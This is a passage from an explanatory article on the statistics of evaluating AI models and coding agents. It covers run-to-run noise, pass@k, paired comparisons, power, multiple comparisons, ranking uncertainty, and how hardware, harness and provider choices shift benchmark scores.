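| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4 | 1.5 | 19.2 | 1.5 |
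| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5 | 1.1 | 63.8 | 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9 | 1.5 | 35.4 | 1.7 |

The gap between the best and worst of the ten runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. A team that ran Devstral-2 once in nano-agent at temperature 0 could have reported 60.6% or 66.6%.

Temperature 0 did not make any configuration more stable. In four of the six pairings, the standard deviation was higher than at the suggested temperature. But a standard deviation from ten runs is uncertain by about a quarter, so this is weak evidence that temperature 0 reduces stability. The drop in DeepSWE's score is much clearer, at 11 points in one harness and 15 in the other.

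Miller warned evaluators against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. Suppose a model answers true/false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across them. At temperature 0 it always picks its likelier answer, so it gets the same half of the questions right on every run. This removes the randomness in each answer but triples the variance of the success rate across questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. A single run then estimates performance on new questions with the same uncertainty as before, and repeating the run no longer reduces it. If the chances are spread unevenly, the average score can also change. An evaluator should therefore use temperature 0 only when the claim is about the model at temperature 0.

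### From a spread to an error bar

The gap between the best and worst run tends to grow as the evaluator adds runs, so it can't serve as an error bar. When scores follow a bell curve, the gap averages about 3.1 standard deviations for ten runs and about 5 for a hundred. Dividing the ten-run gaps of 2.2 and 6.0 points by 3.1 gives standard deviations of roughly 0.7 and 1.9 points, close to the 0.7 to 1.8 that Bjarnason and colleagues calculated directly.

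With the study's median standard deviation of 1.5 points, a single run has a 95% margin of error of ±2.9 points (1.96 × 1.5). The average of ten runs has a standard error of 0.47 points (1.5/√10) and a margin of about ±1.1 points. The multiplier for that margin is 2.26 instead of 1.96 because the standard deviation comes from only ten runs.

These margins apply only to the 500 tasks in the benchmark. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, criticises evaluations that report the standard deviation between runs as their only measure of noise. Every run uses the same tasks, so the spread between runs does not measure how the score would change with different tasks.

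### Solved once or solved every time

An average success rate of one third over ten runs does not show whether an agent solves the same third of the tasks every time or has a one-in-three chance on each task. Pass@k and pass^k distinguish these cases. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed, each averaged over the tasks. Pass@1 is the ordinary success rate.

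To estimate them from m attempts at a task, of which c succeeded, the evaluator counts the ways to choose k attempts. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a:

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k)/C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k)/C(m, k)

Suppose an agent solved a task in 4 of 10 attempts. Of the 252 ways to choose five of those attempts, only 6 contain no success, so pass@5 is 1 − 6/252, or 97.6%. None contain five successes, so pass^5 is 0.

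DeepSWE in R2E-Gym had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If it had solved the same tasks on every run, all three would have been 34.4%. If it had had a 34.4% chance of solving each task on every run, pass@5 would have been 88% and pass^5 about 0.5%. The actual results fall between these two cases. The agent nearly always solves some tasks, almost never solves others and solves many only on some runs. Devstral-2 in nano-agent was more consistent, with a pass@1 of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%.

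Pass@5 matters to someone who can check five attempts and keep one that works, but pass^5 matters more to someone who lets an agent work unsupervised every day. For DeepSWE, pass^5 is less than half the headline score. The evaluator who ran A once can't estimate either measure.

The record of a single successful attempt may hint at whether the agent would succeed again. *AgentLens*, a study of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, labels 10.7% of the successful attempts in its sample "Lucky Passes" because the agent retried blindly, broke things it had already fixed or never checked its work. The label describes messy work, but showing that such a success is less likely to recur would take repeated attempts at the same task.

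### What repetition can buy

Running everything ten times is expensive, and for some claims it gains little. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 99 recent programming problems from LeetCode. Each model attempted each problem five times under each of two prompts, and LeetCode's own judge decided whether each program passed.

Their analysis extends Miller's split of the variance to several runs. They write σ_b² for the variance between tasks and μ_w for the average within-task variance, the part due to luck. If the model makes R independent attempts at each of N tasks, averaging the attempts divides the luck by R but does nothing to the differences between tasks:

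variance of the score = (σ_b² + μ_w/R)/N

With one run, the bracket is σ_b² + μ_w. With unlimited runs it shrinks to σ_b². The most that repetition can do is therefore to divide the variance by

ceiling = 1 + μ_w/σ_b²

The median ceiling was 1.34, after the researchers excluded two models whose settings they could not hold constant. An interval's width is proportional to the square root of the variance, so unlimited repetition would narrow the median model's interval by 1 − 1/√1.34, or about 14%. The ceilings ranged from 1.05 to 1.71, so the intervals would narrow by between 2% and about 23%.

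The ceilings are low because the models were consistent. On average, a model passed all five attempts or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems. Repeating a task that always ends the same way adds no information about the score.

In Miller's toy case, by contrast, the ceiling is 3. Chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so luck accounts for two thirds of the variance and μ_w is twice σ_b². Two runs cut the variance by a third, and four cut it by half. The toy case has many tasks with a chance of success near 50%, where luck adds the most variance, while the LeetCode problems were mostly far too easy or far too hard for any given model. Zhou and colleagues also used a temperature of 0.3, lower than in much work on repeated attempts, and asked for a single program each time. They say their ceiling may not hold at other temperatures or for agents that use tools.

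The SWE-bench experiment gives a rough estimate for agents. DeepSWE in R2E-Gym had a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks, so μ_w was about 500 × 0.015², or 0.11. The total variance of a pass/fail score with a 34.4% success rate is 0.344 × 0.656, or 0.23. About half of the total variance was therefore luck, and the ceiling was about 2. The same calculation gives ceilings from about 1.2 to 2.2 for the six configurations at their suggested temperatures. These estimates are imprecise because they come from only ten runs, but they suggest that repetition helps more for some agents than for the typical model on LeetCode.

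### The pooling mistake

If an evaluator has 495 results from five runs of 99 problems, putting n = 495 into the usual standard error formula gives the wrong interval, whichever claim the evaluator wants to make.

The pooled formula gives a variance of (σ_b² + μ_w)/(NR). For a claim about new tasks, this wrongly divides the between-task variance σ_b² by R, as if every repeat had used a new task. In the LeetCode data, σ_b² made up a median 74.4% of the variance of a single attempt. At that share, with five runs, the correct variance is 1 + 4 × 0.744 ≈ 3.98 times the pooled one, so the correct interval is about twice as wide.

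If a claim is only about these 99 problems, the variance formula should not include differences between tasks. The correct variance is then μ_w/(NR), about a quarter of the pooled variance, so the interval is about half as wide.

The results for GPT-4.1, which scored 59.6%, show both errors. Its pooled 95% interval was 8.6 points wide, while the interval for new problems was 18.2 points wide and the one for the fixed set was 4.1. Zhou and colleagues also simulated data resembling three of their models, and the pooled 95% intervals contained the success rate on new problems only 60% to 72% of the time. A critic has good reason to reject an interval built this way, even if the evaluator did far more work than someone who ran the test once.

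### What one run can support

Bjarnason and colleagues call single-run evaluation "methodologically unsound", while the LeetCode study finds that a single run gives most of the available precision. The two positions are compatible once the estimand is specified.

One run over many independent tasks is enough to calculate a valid confidence interval for a claim about new tasks. The usual formula accounts for both the differences between tasks and the chance variation in each attempt, so the 4.3-point margin calculated for A from one run needs no adjustment, provided the tasks behave like a random sample. More runs would narrow it somewhat.

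With one run, the evaluator cannot separate the two parts, and so cannot estimate run-to-run noise, tell a reliable agent from an erratic one, or compute a good interval for the fixed set of tasks. The 4.3-point margin is safe for the fixed set but probably much too wide, so the evaluator would miss small real differences on those tasks.

Suppose A's average within-task variance is 0.05. A's run-to-run standard deviation is then √(0.05/500), or 1 percentage point. The total variance is 0.62 × 0.38, or 0.236, which leaves 0.186 for differences between tasks. The ceiling is therefore 0.236/0.186, or about 1.27. The margins of error, in percentage points either side, are as follows.

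| Runs | Claim about all such tasks | Claim about these 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| Unlimited | 3.8 | 0 |

The company described earlier has a 60% threshold for extra safeguards. If A kept averaging 62%, five runs would show convincingly that it solves more than 60% of these 500 tasks. Showing that it solves more than 60% of all such tasks would require more tasks, because the lower end of the interval would never rise above 58.2%, however many runs were added.

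Repeating runs usually helps more when comparing two models than when measuring one. Many of the same tasks are hard for both models, so much of the variation between tasks cancels out. Wang found that run-to-run noise is then typically larger than the remaining variation between tasks.

### How many runs to make

The evaluator should choose the estimand before choosing the number of runs. Wang thinks a claim about a fixed set of questions makes sense only when the questions matter in themselves, as in a driving theory test with published questions or a list of important open problems. This is a little strict, because a developer who wants to know whether a change to an agent improved its results on a standard benchmark is also asking about a fixed set. But readers of a published score nearly always take it as evidence about new tasks.

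The next step is a pilot of two or three runs to measure the within-task variance. For each task, the evaluator takes the share of attempts that succeeded, s, and calculates s(1 − s) × R/(R − 1). The average over all tasks estimates μ_w. With two runs, this is half the proportion of tasks on which they disagree, so A's value of 0.05 would mean that two runs ended differently on 50 of the 500 tasks. Subtracting μ_w from the total variance estimates σ_b². A pilot this small gives only rough estimates. In the LeetCode data, predictions of the ceiling on half the problems, made from two runs on the other half, had an average error of about 0.25, when the typical ceiling was only 0.34 above its minimum of 1. An evaluator can still use the pilot to judge whether repetition is nearly useless or well worth doing.

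For a claim about new tasks, Miller's rule is to add runs until μ_w/R is small compared with σ_b², after which further runs hardly change the standard error. For A, the ratio of μ_w/R to σ_b² is 0.27 with one run, 0.13 with two and 0.05 with five, so two or three runs are enough.

If the evaluator can also write new tasks, cost comes into it. Let c_p be the cost of creating and checking one task and c_g the cost of one attempt. N tasks with R attempts each cost N(c_p + R × c_g). For a fixed budget, the variance is lowest when

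R = √(μ_w × c_p/(σ_b² × c_g))

If a new task costs as much as 100 attempts, the best choice for A is √(0.27 × 100), or about five runs. If it costs as much as four attempts, one run is best, with the rest of the money spent on more tasks. The exact number of runs matters little. Zhou and colleagues calculate that making five runs when 16 would be ideal widens the interval by only 1.3%.

For a claim about the fixed set, the required number follows from the margin the evaluator wants:

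R = (1.96 × run-to-run standard deviation/margin)²

Agent A would need four runs for a margin of 1 point and 16 for half a point. Detecting a small difference between two agents on the same fixed set takes more runs. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that each agent needs 9 runs for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point improvement and 36 for a 1-point improvement. One run each is enough to detect a 10-point improvement.

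Ortin (2026), in *SafeLLM4SE*, proposes choosing the number of runs as results come in. The evaluator first sets a target width for the interval and a budget, then adds runs until the interval is narrow enough or the money runs out. This saves runs on stable systems. The evaluator has to set the target before seeing any scores, or a critic will suspect that the runs stopped when the average looked good. A minimum number of runs is also necessary, because the first few may agree by luck and make the interval too narrow.

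Some evaluations need no repeats. If a multiple-choice test asks for the answer in a single token, without reasoning first, the evaluator can use the probability the model assigns to the correct option as the score. Miller points out that this completely removes the randomness from sampling answers.

All these calculations assume that the repeated attempts are independent. If a provider stores the first answer and returns it for each repeat, the within-task variance will look like zero and the model will seem perfectly consistent. Zhou and colleagues could not rule this out, because they sent all five attempts in one job and did not know the order in which the provider processed them. They suggest recording the time of each request or mixing the order of attempts across tasks.

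## When is one model really ahead of another?

Model A scores 62% and model B scores 58%, but B's developer says that A's lead is due to chance. The method of comparison partly determines whether the evaluator can answer this objection, because the same results give a margin of error of 6.1 points with one method and 4.3 points with another.

### Comparing totals or comparing tasks

The simplest method uses only the two percentages. The variances of independent quantities add, so the standard error of the lead is √(SE_A² + SE_B²). Here that is √(2.17² + 2.21²), or 3.10 points. The 95% interval for the lead is 4 ± 6.1 points and the p-value is about 0.20, so B's developer has a good case.

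This unpaired method suits two models that took different tests, but A and B attempted the same tasks, and tasks that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other. If the evaluator happened to pick an easy set, both scores would rise and the lead would hardly change. The unpaired method counts this shared variation in scores as uncertainty about the lead.

A paired comparison removes it by working with the difference on each task: +1 if only A solved it, −1 if only B did, and 0 otherwise. The average difference is the lead. If only A solved b of the n tasks and only B solved c, the variance of the differences is

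V = (b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²

and the standard error of the lead is √(V/n). With b = 70 and c = 50, V is 0.238 and the standard error is 2.18 points. The interval is now 4 ± 4.3 points, or −0.3 to 8.3, and the p-value is about 0.07. A's lead looks more solid than before, but the interval still includes zero.

Miller gives an equivalent formula that uses the correlation r between the two models' task scores:

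SE = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

For A and B, r is 0.50. He recommends publishing r with each comparison so readers can check the paired result without seeing every task. If the tasks come in groups, the clustered standard error described earlier also applies to the differences.

McNemar's test, the usual test for paired pass/fail results, uses only the 120 tasks that exactly one model solved. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains that tasks both systems solve or both fail carry no information about which is better. The same lead can therefore be weak or strong evidence. If A had solved 20 tasks that B failed and B had solved none that A failed, the lead would still be 4 points, but the p-value would be about 0.000002.

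McNemar's test comes in several versions, and a critic may ask which one the evaluator used. For A and B, the exact version gives a p-value of 0.08, while the mid-p version, which Arawjo recommends for small evaluations, gives 0.07. The evaluator should name a version in advance, because different versions can give p-values on opposite sides of 0.05.

Readers often have only the percentages. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many benchmarks, V is close to p(1 − p), the variance of a single model's score. The paired margin for a lead is then about the same as the margin for one score. This holds for A and B, where both margins are 4.3 points.

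### Why overlapping intervals do not prove a tie

A's interval runs from 57.7% to 66.3% and B's from 53.7% to 62.3%. B's developer might point to the overlap and call the result a tie.

One model's lead over another can be statistically significant even when their confidence intervals overlap. If each score has a margin of error of m, the intervals stop overlapping only when the lead exceeds 2m. The margin of error for the lead is smaller than 2m because the variances add, not the margins. It is √2 × m, or 1.41m, in an unpaired comparison and usually about m in a paired one. With 500 tasks and scores near 60%, the intervals overlap until the lead reaches 8.6 points, but a paired comparison would usually find a lead of 5 points significant.

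In the LeetCode study by Zhou and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 41.6% and Qwen-Turbo scored 34.7%. Each score's interval was more than 18 points wide, so the two intervals overlapped over most of their length. The paired comparison still showed a difference between the two models at the 95% level.

If two models' confidence intervals don't overlap, the lead is always significant, because the margin of error for the lead can never exceed the sum of the two models' separate margins.

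### What five runs change

Repeating each task did little to reduce the uncertainty in A's own score, but it does more to reduce the uncertainty in A's lead over B. Suppose, as before, that A has an average within-task variance of 0.05, and that B has the same. Subtracting one score from the other cancels much of the shared task difficulty, but the luck in A's attempts is independent of the luck in B's, so the two variances add up to 0.10. The remaining 0.138 of V comes from real differences between the models from task to task. Luck therefore makes up 42% of the variance of the lead, compared with 21% of the variance of A's score.

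With R runs of each model, the variance per task is

V = 0.138 + 0.10/R

Averaging five runs reduces the variance of the per-question difference between the models from 0.238 to 0.158. The margin of error for the lead falls from 4.3 points to 3.5, compared with 3.9 for model A's own score. If the average lead were still 4 points, the interval would be 0.5 to 7.5 points and the p-value about 0.025.

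Wang's measurements suggest that the gain can be larger in practice. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, he calculates that a model scoring about 50% needs an 11-point lead for significance in an unpaired comparison with one run. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and averaging over many attempts as well reduces it to between 2 and 4. He also compared two versions of a model trained from the same starting point, using SWE-bench Verified. With one attempt per task, the lead was 1.7 standard errors, short of the 1.96 needed. Averaging each version's results over five consecutive stages of training raised it to 3.5. Closely related models share most of their strengths and weaknesses, so nearly all the noise that remains after pairing is luck.

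A's lead might not stay at 4 points. Under these assumptions, the lead on the 500 tasks varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so the average over five runs could easily be 3 or 5. At 3 points the p-value would be about 0.09, and at 5 it would be about 0.005. An evaluator who reruns the test has to report the new average, even if it weakens the claim.

If the claim is only that A does better on these 500 tasks, five runs would give a margin of error of 1.2 points, and an average lead of 4 points would then be beyond reasonable dispute.

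### How many tasks would settle it

The evaluator could have worked out in advance whether 500 tasks were enough. A lead counts as significant when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true lead is δ, the observed leads scatter around δ, and 80% of them are larger than δ minus 0.84 standard errors. For an 80% chance of significance, that lower point has to reach the threshold:

δ − 0.84 × SE = 1.96 × SE

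So δ must be 2.80 standard errors. Substituting √(V/n) for the standard error and solving for n gives

n = 7.85 × V/δ²

To detect a 4-point lead with one run of each model per task, the evaluator needs 7.85 × 0.238/0.04², or about 1,170 tasks. With five runs, V is 0.158 and about 780 tasks are enough. The five-run plan saves 390 tasks but takes 7,800 attempts instead of 2,340, so it makes sense only if writing those tasks would cost more than running the extra 5,460 attempts.

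With the actual 500 tasks and one run, the chance of detecting a true 4-point lead was only about 45%. The p-value of 0.07 is therefore poor evidence that the models are equal.

Smaller tests are much worse at detecting differences between models. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026), a study of reliability in AI agents, calculated what its own 60-task comparisons could detect. Even if every changed result favours one system, an exact test needs six such changes, a 10-point lead, to reach significance, because five give a p-value of 2 × 0.5⁵, or about 0.06. A change that really fixed 5% of tasks would have produced a significant result only 7.9% of the time, and detecting it reliably would have taken 157 tasks.

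The same problem affects scores for parts of a benchmark. *PolyRoute* (2026) tests systems in twelve languages with 322 tasks, about 26 per language. Under its stricter 0.01 threshold, two systems that disagree on a quarter of the tasks need a 34-point gap to be told apart within one language. The benchmark therefore does not rank systems by language.

To use the formula, the evaluator needs a value for V before running the test. This can come from a pilot or earlier results with similar models. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises adding a margin to the number of tasks because a pilot's estimate is uncertain. The target lead should be the smallest one that would matter to a reader. If the evaluator instead uses the observed lead in the formula, the result adds little to the p-value.

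### Why small tests exaggerate

A test with too few tasks also exaggerates the leads it detects. With 500 tasks and one run, only observed leads above 4.3 points are significant. If A's true lead is 4 points, every significant result in its favour is an overestimate, and the average lead in those results would be about 5.9 points.

The exaggeration grows as the true lead shrinks. If A's true lead were 2 points, about 15% of evaluations would yield a significant lead, and the average lead in those evaluations would be 5.4 points, nearly three times the truth. With 1,170 tasks and a true lead of 4 points, the average significant lead would be 4.5 points.

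A critic can still object that a statistically significant lead may be exaggerated. When a small evaluation reports a lead just above its significance threshold, the true lead is probably smaller, especially if evaluations with non-significant results went unpublished. The evaluator can answer with a power calculation made before the evaluation, or by repeating the comparison on new tasks. The repeated comparison avoids the exaggeration if the evaluator publishes it regardless of the result.

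### One comparison out of ten

Suppose the evaluator ran models A and B five times each, got a p-value of 0.025 for the difference between them, and then admitted that this was one of ten comparisons. If there were no real differences and the ten comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of comparisons. With ten comparisons, each needs a p-value below 0.005, so A's lead is not significant. Holm's version is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next smallest with 0.05/9 and so on, stopping at the first failure. If A's lead had the smallest p-value, it would fail this test too.

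Arawjo considers Bonferroni too strict for most AI evaluations, because the results of comparisons that share tasks tend to be correlated. Ten comparisons that always agreed would carry the same risk of a false alarm as one. For evaluations with at least 30 tasks, he recommends the Romano–Wolf procedure, which uses resampling to measure how closely the comparisons are related and sets the thresholds accordingly. A lead that fails under Bonferroni may pass under Romano–Wolf, but the evaluator should choose the procedure before seeing the results.

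The correction also depends on which comparisons are grouped together, and people can reasonably disagree about that. Evaluators have a good argument for judging A against B at the 0.05 level, and correcting only the other comparisons, if they named it as the main comparison before the test, but not if they noticed it among ten results afterwards.

Large leaderboards involve hundreds of comparisons. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) examined the thirty best entries on SWE-bench Verified, which form 435 pairs. McNemar's test found a significant difference at the 0.05 level in 194 pairs, but only 41 remained significant after Holm's correction for multiple comparisons.

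### Can anyone trust a ranking?

A ranking implies that each model is better than the one below it. Zhou and colleagues checked this for the 16 models in the LeetCode study using a paired bootstrap. They resampled the problems and the attempts 2,000 times, with the same problems for every model, and reranked the models each time.

Twelve of the 15 pairs of models adjacent in the ranking were unresolved at the 95% level. The three resolved pairs had leads of at least 6.9 points, and the largest unresolved lead was 5.5 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the top model with 86.7%, finished first in 57% of the resamples, o4-mini in 35% and DeepSeek-R1 in 11% (the total exceeds 100% because of ties). The researchers did not correct for making 15 comparisons, but a correction could only have increased the number of unresolved pairs.

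With 99 problems, the study had little power to separate models a few points apart, so a larger benchmark might show which model leads in some of the unresolved pairs. But even a much larger benchmark can have too few questions. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning with 12,032 questions. For four of the nine pairs of neighbors in the ranking, 12,032 questions were too few to detect a lead of the observed size with 80% power after allowing for nine comparisons.

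Whether a test can distinguish two models depends as much on the gap between their scores as on the number of tasks. Among the top thirty entries on SWE-bench Verified, McNemar's test found no significant difference in any of the 29 adjacent pairs, and the smallest p-value was 0.545. On the full SWE-bench test set, which has 2,294 tasks and entries scoring from 0.2% to 52.6%, it found a significant difference in 14 of 23 adjacent pairs. A leaderboard's order can therefore be informative when scores are spread out, but nearly meaningless when they bunch at the top, where readers pay most attention.

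A more honest leaderboard would show a range of ranks for each model. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) argues for confidence intervals on ranks rather than scores, and builds them from tests between models. In a simple version, a model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models that significantly beat it, and its worst is the total number of models minus the number it significantly beats. The LeetCode study used the bootstrap instead, and ranked GPT-4.1 ninth with a 95% range of 8 to 11.

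The ranges can be much wider. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) found that models tied for ninth and tenth on SWE-bench Verified had an 80% range of ranks 5 to 21. It also grouped seven models into tiers on Tau2, a benchmark for customer-service agents. The top tier included five models on airline tasks and five on retail tasks. On telecom tasks, the leader was alone in the top tier when the analysis treated all tasks as independent, but that result was sensitive to grouping tasks about related issues.

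### Two votes out of 57,477

Some rankings rest on votes instead of test scores. On Chatbot Arena, a user enters a prompt, reads answers from two models and picks the better one. The site turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a score θ and assumes that

probability that model i beats model j = 1/(1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

The fitted scores are those that make the recorded votes most probable.

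Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, asked how few votes someone would have to delete to change the leader. Because trying every possible set of votes would take far too long, they estimated how much the gap between two models' scores would change if each vote counted slightly less. Surprising votes, such as a win for a weak model over a strong one, have the most influence. The researchers deleted the votes that contributed most to the gap, then refitted the full ranking model to check whether the order had changed. Refitting rules out false alarms, but the method can miss sets of votes that matter only in combination.

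Deleting two of the 57,477 votes in a public Chatbot Arena dataset was enough to swap the top two models, both preview versions of GPT-4. In each of the two votes, a user had preferred a much weaker model, Vicuna-13b or Stripedhyena-nous-7b, to a GPT-4 version. The paper reporting this result is inconsistent about which version was originally first, but the losses must have been the runner-up's, because deleting a model's losses can only help it.

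This objection is separate from sampling error. A confidence interval describes how the ranking would vary across different random samples of votes. Huang and colleagues looked for the most damaging deletion from the votes the site actually had. When they deleted 1% of the votes at random, about 575 of them, the leader stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. A random deletion of that size would almost never include both of the two votes that mattered.

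A significant lead can still be fragile in this way. Suppose A and B attempted 50,000 tasks and disagreed on 24% of them, as they did before. A half-point lead for A would be significant, with a p-value of about 0.02, but deleting 250 tasks that only A solved, or 0.5% of the data, would erase it. In the original example, A's lead is not significant, yet erasing it takes 20 of the 500 tasks, or 4%. More data makes smaller leads significant, and smaller leads can be erased by deleting a smaller share of the data.

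Fragility matters most when a few observations might be wrong. In The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*, the study's senior author, Tamara Broderick, suggests that a voter may have clicked the wrong button or not paid attention. The ranking's owner can inspect the influential votes, but should not delete them just because they look odd. Any rule for removing bad votes has to apply equally to votes for and against every model.

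The two-vote result is weak evidence about Chatbot Arena's current ranking, because the dataset covers models from the GPT-4 era and the top two were almost tied. After the researchers removed every vote involving the second-placed model, changing the leader took 38 deletions. Narrow margins do not fully explain the ranking's sensitivity, however, because even with the second- to fifth-placed models all removed, deleting only 63 votes, about 0.1% of the original total, changed the leader.

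Chatbot Arena also publishes ranks that allow for uncertainty, in which a model falls below another only if their confidence intervals don't overlap. Deleting 29 votes was enough to change which models shared first place under that rule. MT-bench, a set of 80 designed questions with mostly expert voters, was much less sensitive to deleted votes. Changing its leader took the deletion of 92 of 3,355 votes. The researchers think the questions and voters may explain the difference, but they did not vary either separately.

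### When a lead needs no test

Developers sometimes reply that a large lead needs no further statistical support, and they can be right. The variance V cannot exceed 1, because the two models' scores on a task differ by at most 1. The margin for a lead is therefore at most 1.96/√n. For 500 independent tasks, that is 8.8 percentage points, however the two models' successes overlap. If A had beaten B by 20 percentage points, a reader could dismiss chance as the explanation without seeing the task results. Correcting for ten comparisons would raise the limit only to 12.6 percentage points.

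The limit above which a difference counts as large depends on the number of tasks, and with 26 tasks it is 38 points. The limit also rises when tasks come in groups. If the differences within each of the 50 projects imagined earlier had a correlation of 0.2, it would rise from 8.8 points to 14.7.

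## How far can the test setup move the score?

B's developer can accept every interval calculated so far and still object that B lost the comparison because of the evaluator's setup. The intervals measure only chance variation, so they can't rule this out.

Suppose B would solve 62% of tasks of this kind on a well-configured machine, but a tight memory limit costs it 4 points. Its expected score is then 58%. With 500 tasks the 95% interval extends 4.3 points either side of the score, and it contains the correct 62% in only about 56% of repetitions. With 5,000 tasks the margin shrinks to 1.4 points, and the interval contains 62% less than once in 10,000 repetitions. In general,

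average squared error = (systematic error)² + variance of one task's score/n

and only the second term shrinks as n grows.

Seryakov, a former particle physicist at CERN, compares this to measuring a cube with a bad ruler in *The Missing Error Bars in AI Research That Nobody Talks About*. He once bought two rulers whose centimetres had different lengths. Measuring the cube repeatedly with one of them shows how much the readings vary, but not whether the ruler is right. He knows of no general formula for systematic error, so experimenters have to think of conditions that shouldn't affect the result, change them and check whether it moves.

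### Memory limits on a coding benchmark

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) began when the company noticed that its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark for coding agents, did not match the public leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors, most of which were unrelated to the model's ability.

Each task runs in a container, an isolated environment with its own allowance of memory and processor time. Container software has separate settings for the amount it reserves and the limit at which it kills the container. Anthropic's cluster set both to the benchmark's recommended amount, so a brief spike in memory use could end an attempt. The leaderboard's provider tolerated temporary spikes.

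Anthropic then ran the same Claude model, in the same harness and on the same tasks, under six resource configurations, ranging from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no cap. Infrastructure errors fell at every step, from 5.8% to 0.5%, and the success rate was 6 percentage points higher without a cap than under strict enforcement (p < 0.01).

Fewer crashes cannot explain all of that gain. Infrastructure errors fell by 5.3 points, so success would have risen by less than 6 points even if every rescued attempt had succeeded, and most of those attempts would have failed anyway. Between strict enforcement and three times the recommended resources, errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but Anthropic detected no change in the success rate (p = 0.40). Beyond three times the recommended resources, errors fell by another 1.6 points, while success rose by almost 4 points.

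The extra memory let the agent use methods that don't work on a smaller machine. For example, when asked to fit a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model, some AI models start by installing the standard Python data-science packages. Under a tight limit, the container runs out of memory before they write any of the solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch, which needs much less memory. The memory limit therefore partly determines which model's approach works.

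Anthropic also varied the memory on 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten attempts at each. Scores were 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory. Anthropic expected a smaller effect because these tasks need fewer resources. The evidence is also weaker. If luck added as much variance per task as it did for DeepSWE (about 0.11), the difference would have a standard error of about 1 point and could be due to chance.

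As a rule of thumb, Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard leads below 3 points until they know that the configurations match. Scores on Terminal-Bench varied by just under 2 points across moderate resource settings, and sampling error adds to that. The 3-point threshold may be too strict for less demanding tasks, but between the most extreme resource settings, hardware alone could produce a 6-point lead. The effect had the same direction in several of Anthropic's own models, but its size varied. Anthropic has not rigorously tested other companies' models.

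### Harnesses and providers

Changing the harness can move a score more than changing the hardware does. Harnesses differ in their instructions and tools, in how they handle conversations that get too long, and in when they stop. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that changing the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports a similar difference on SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder benchmark, where Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product.

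An open model's score can also depend on which company hosts it. When Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different providers, every model's score varied by provider. Some providers rejected requests that came too fast, cut answers short, or allowed fewer tokens than advertised. One did not receive the reasoning-effort setting, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three levels.

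Epoch counted an answer as wrong if errors continued after three retries. This makes the providers look further apart than they would in Epoch's published evaluations, where it normally clears such errors before reporting a score. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to these providers, sponsored the credits for the tests on its platform. Prompts and temperature seemed to matter less. gpt-oss scored between 74% and 80% when Epoch varied them, but on 198 questions Epoch saw the same amount of variation when it repeated a single setup.

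The choice of AI model affects scores more than the choice of harness. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) fits a mixed-effects model to scores from many benchmarks. After adjusting for benchmark difficulty, the strongest and weakest AI models were 45 points apart, while the best and worst harnesses were 9 points apart. The 45-point gap depends on how weak the weakest model in the sample is. Models ranked next to each other near the top of a leaderboard are often only a few points apart, so a 9-point harness effect could reorder them.

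### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games that an AI system has to work out without instructions. The score depends on how many levels the system completes and how many actions it needs compared with people. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. Its report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives the model's best scores as 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in the other.

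The Standard harness, which gave 62.7%, offers every model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness, which gave 99.9%, uses memory features designed by OpenAI that preserve the model's private reasoning from one action to the next and condense long histories.

The two best scores also came from different reasoning settings. The gap between the harnesses was 36 points when both used "max" and 45 when both used "high". ARC Prize uses a single run for each score, so noise may account for a few of these points, but the gap is far too large for it to explain. The lowest of the six Provider Adapter scores, 96.7% with reasoning effort set to "none", was 34 points above the highest Standard score.

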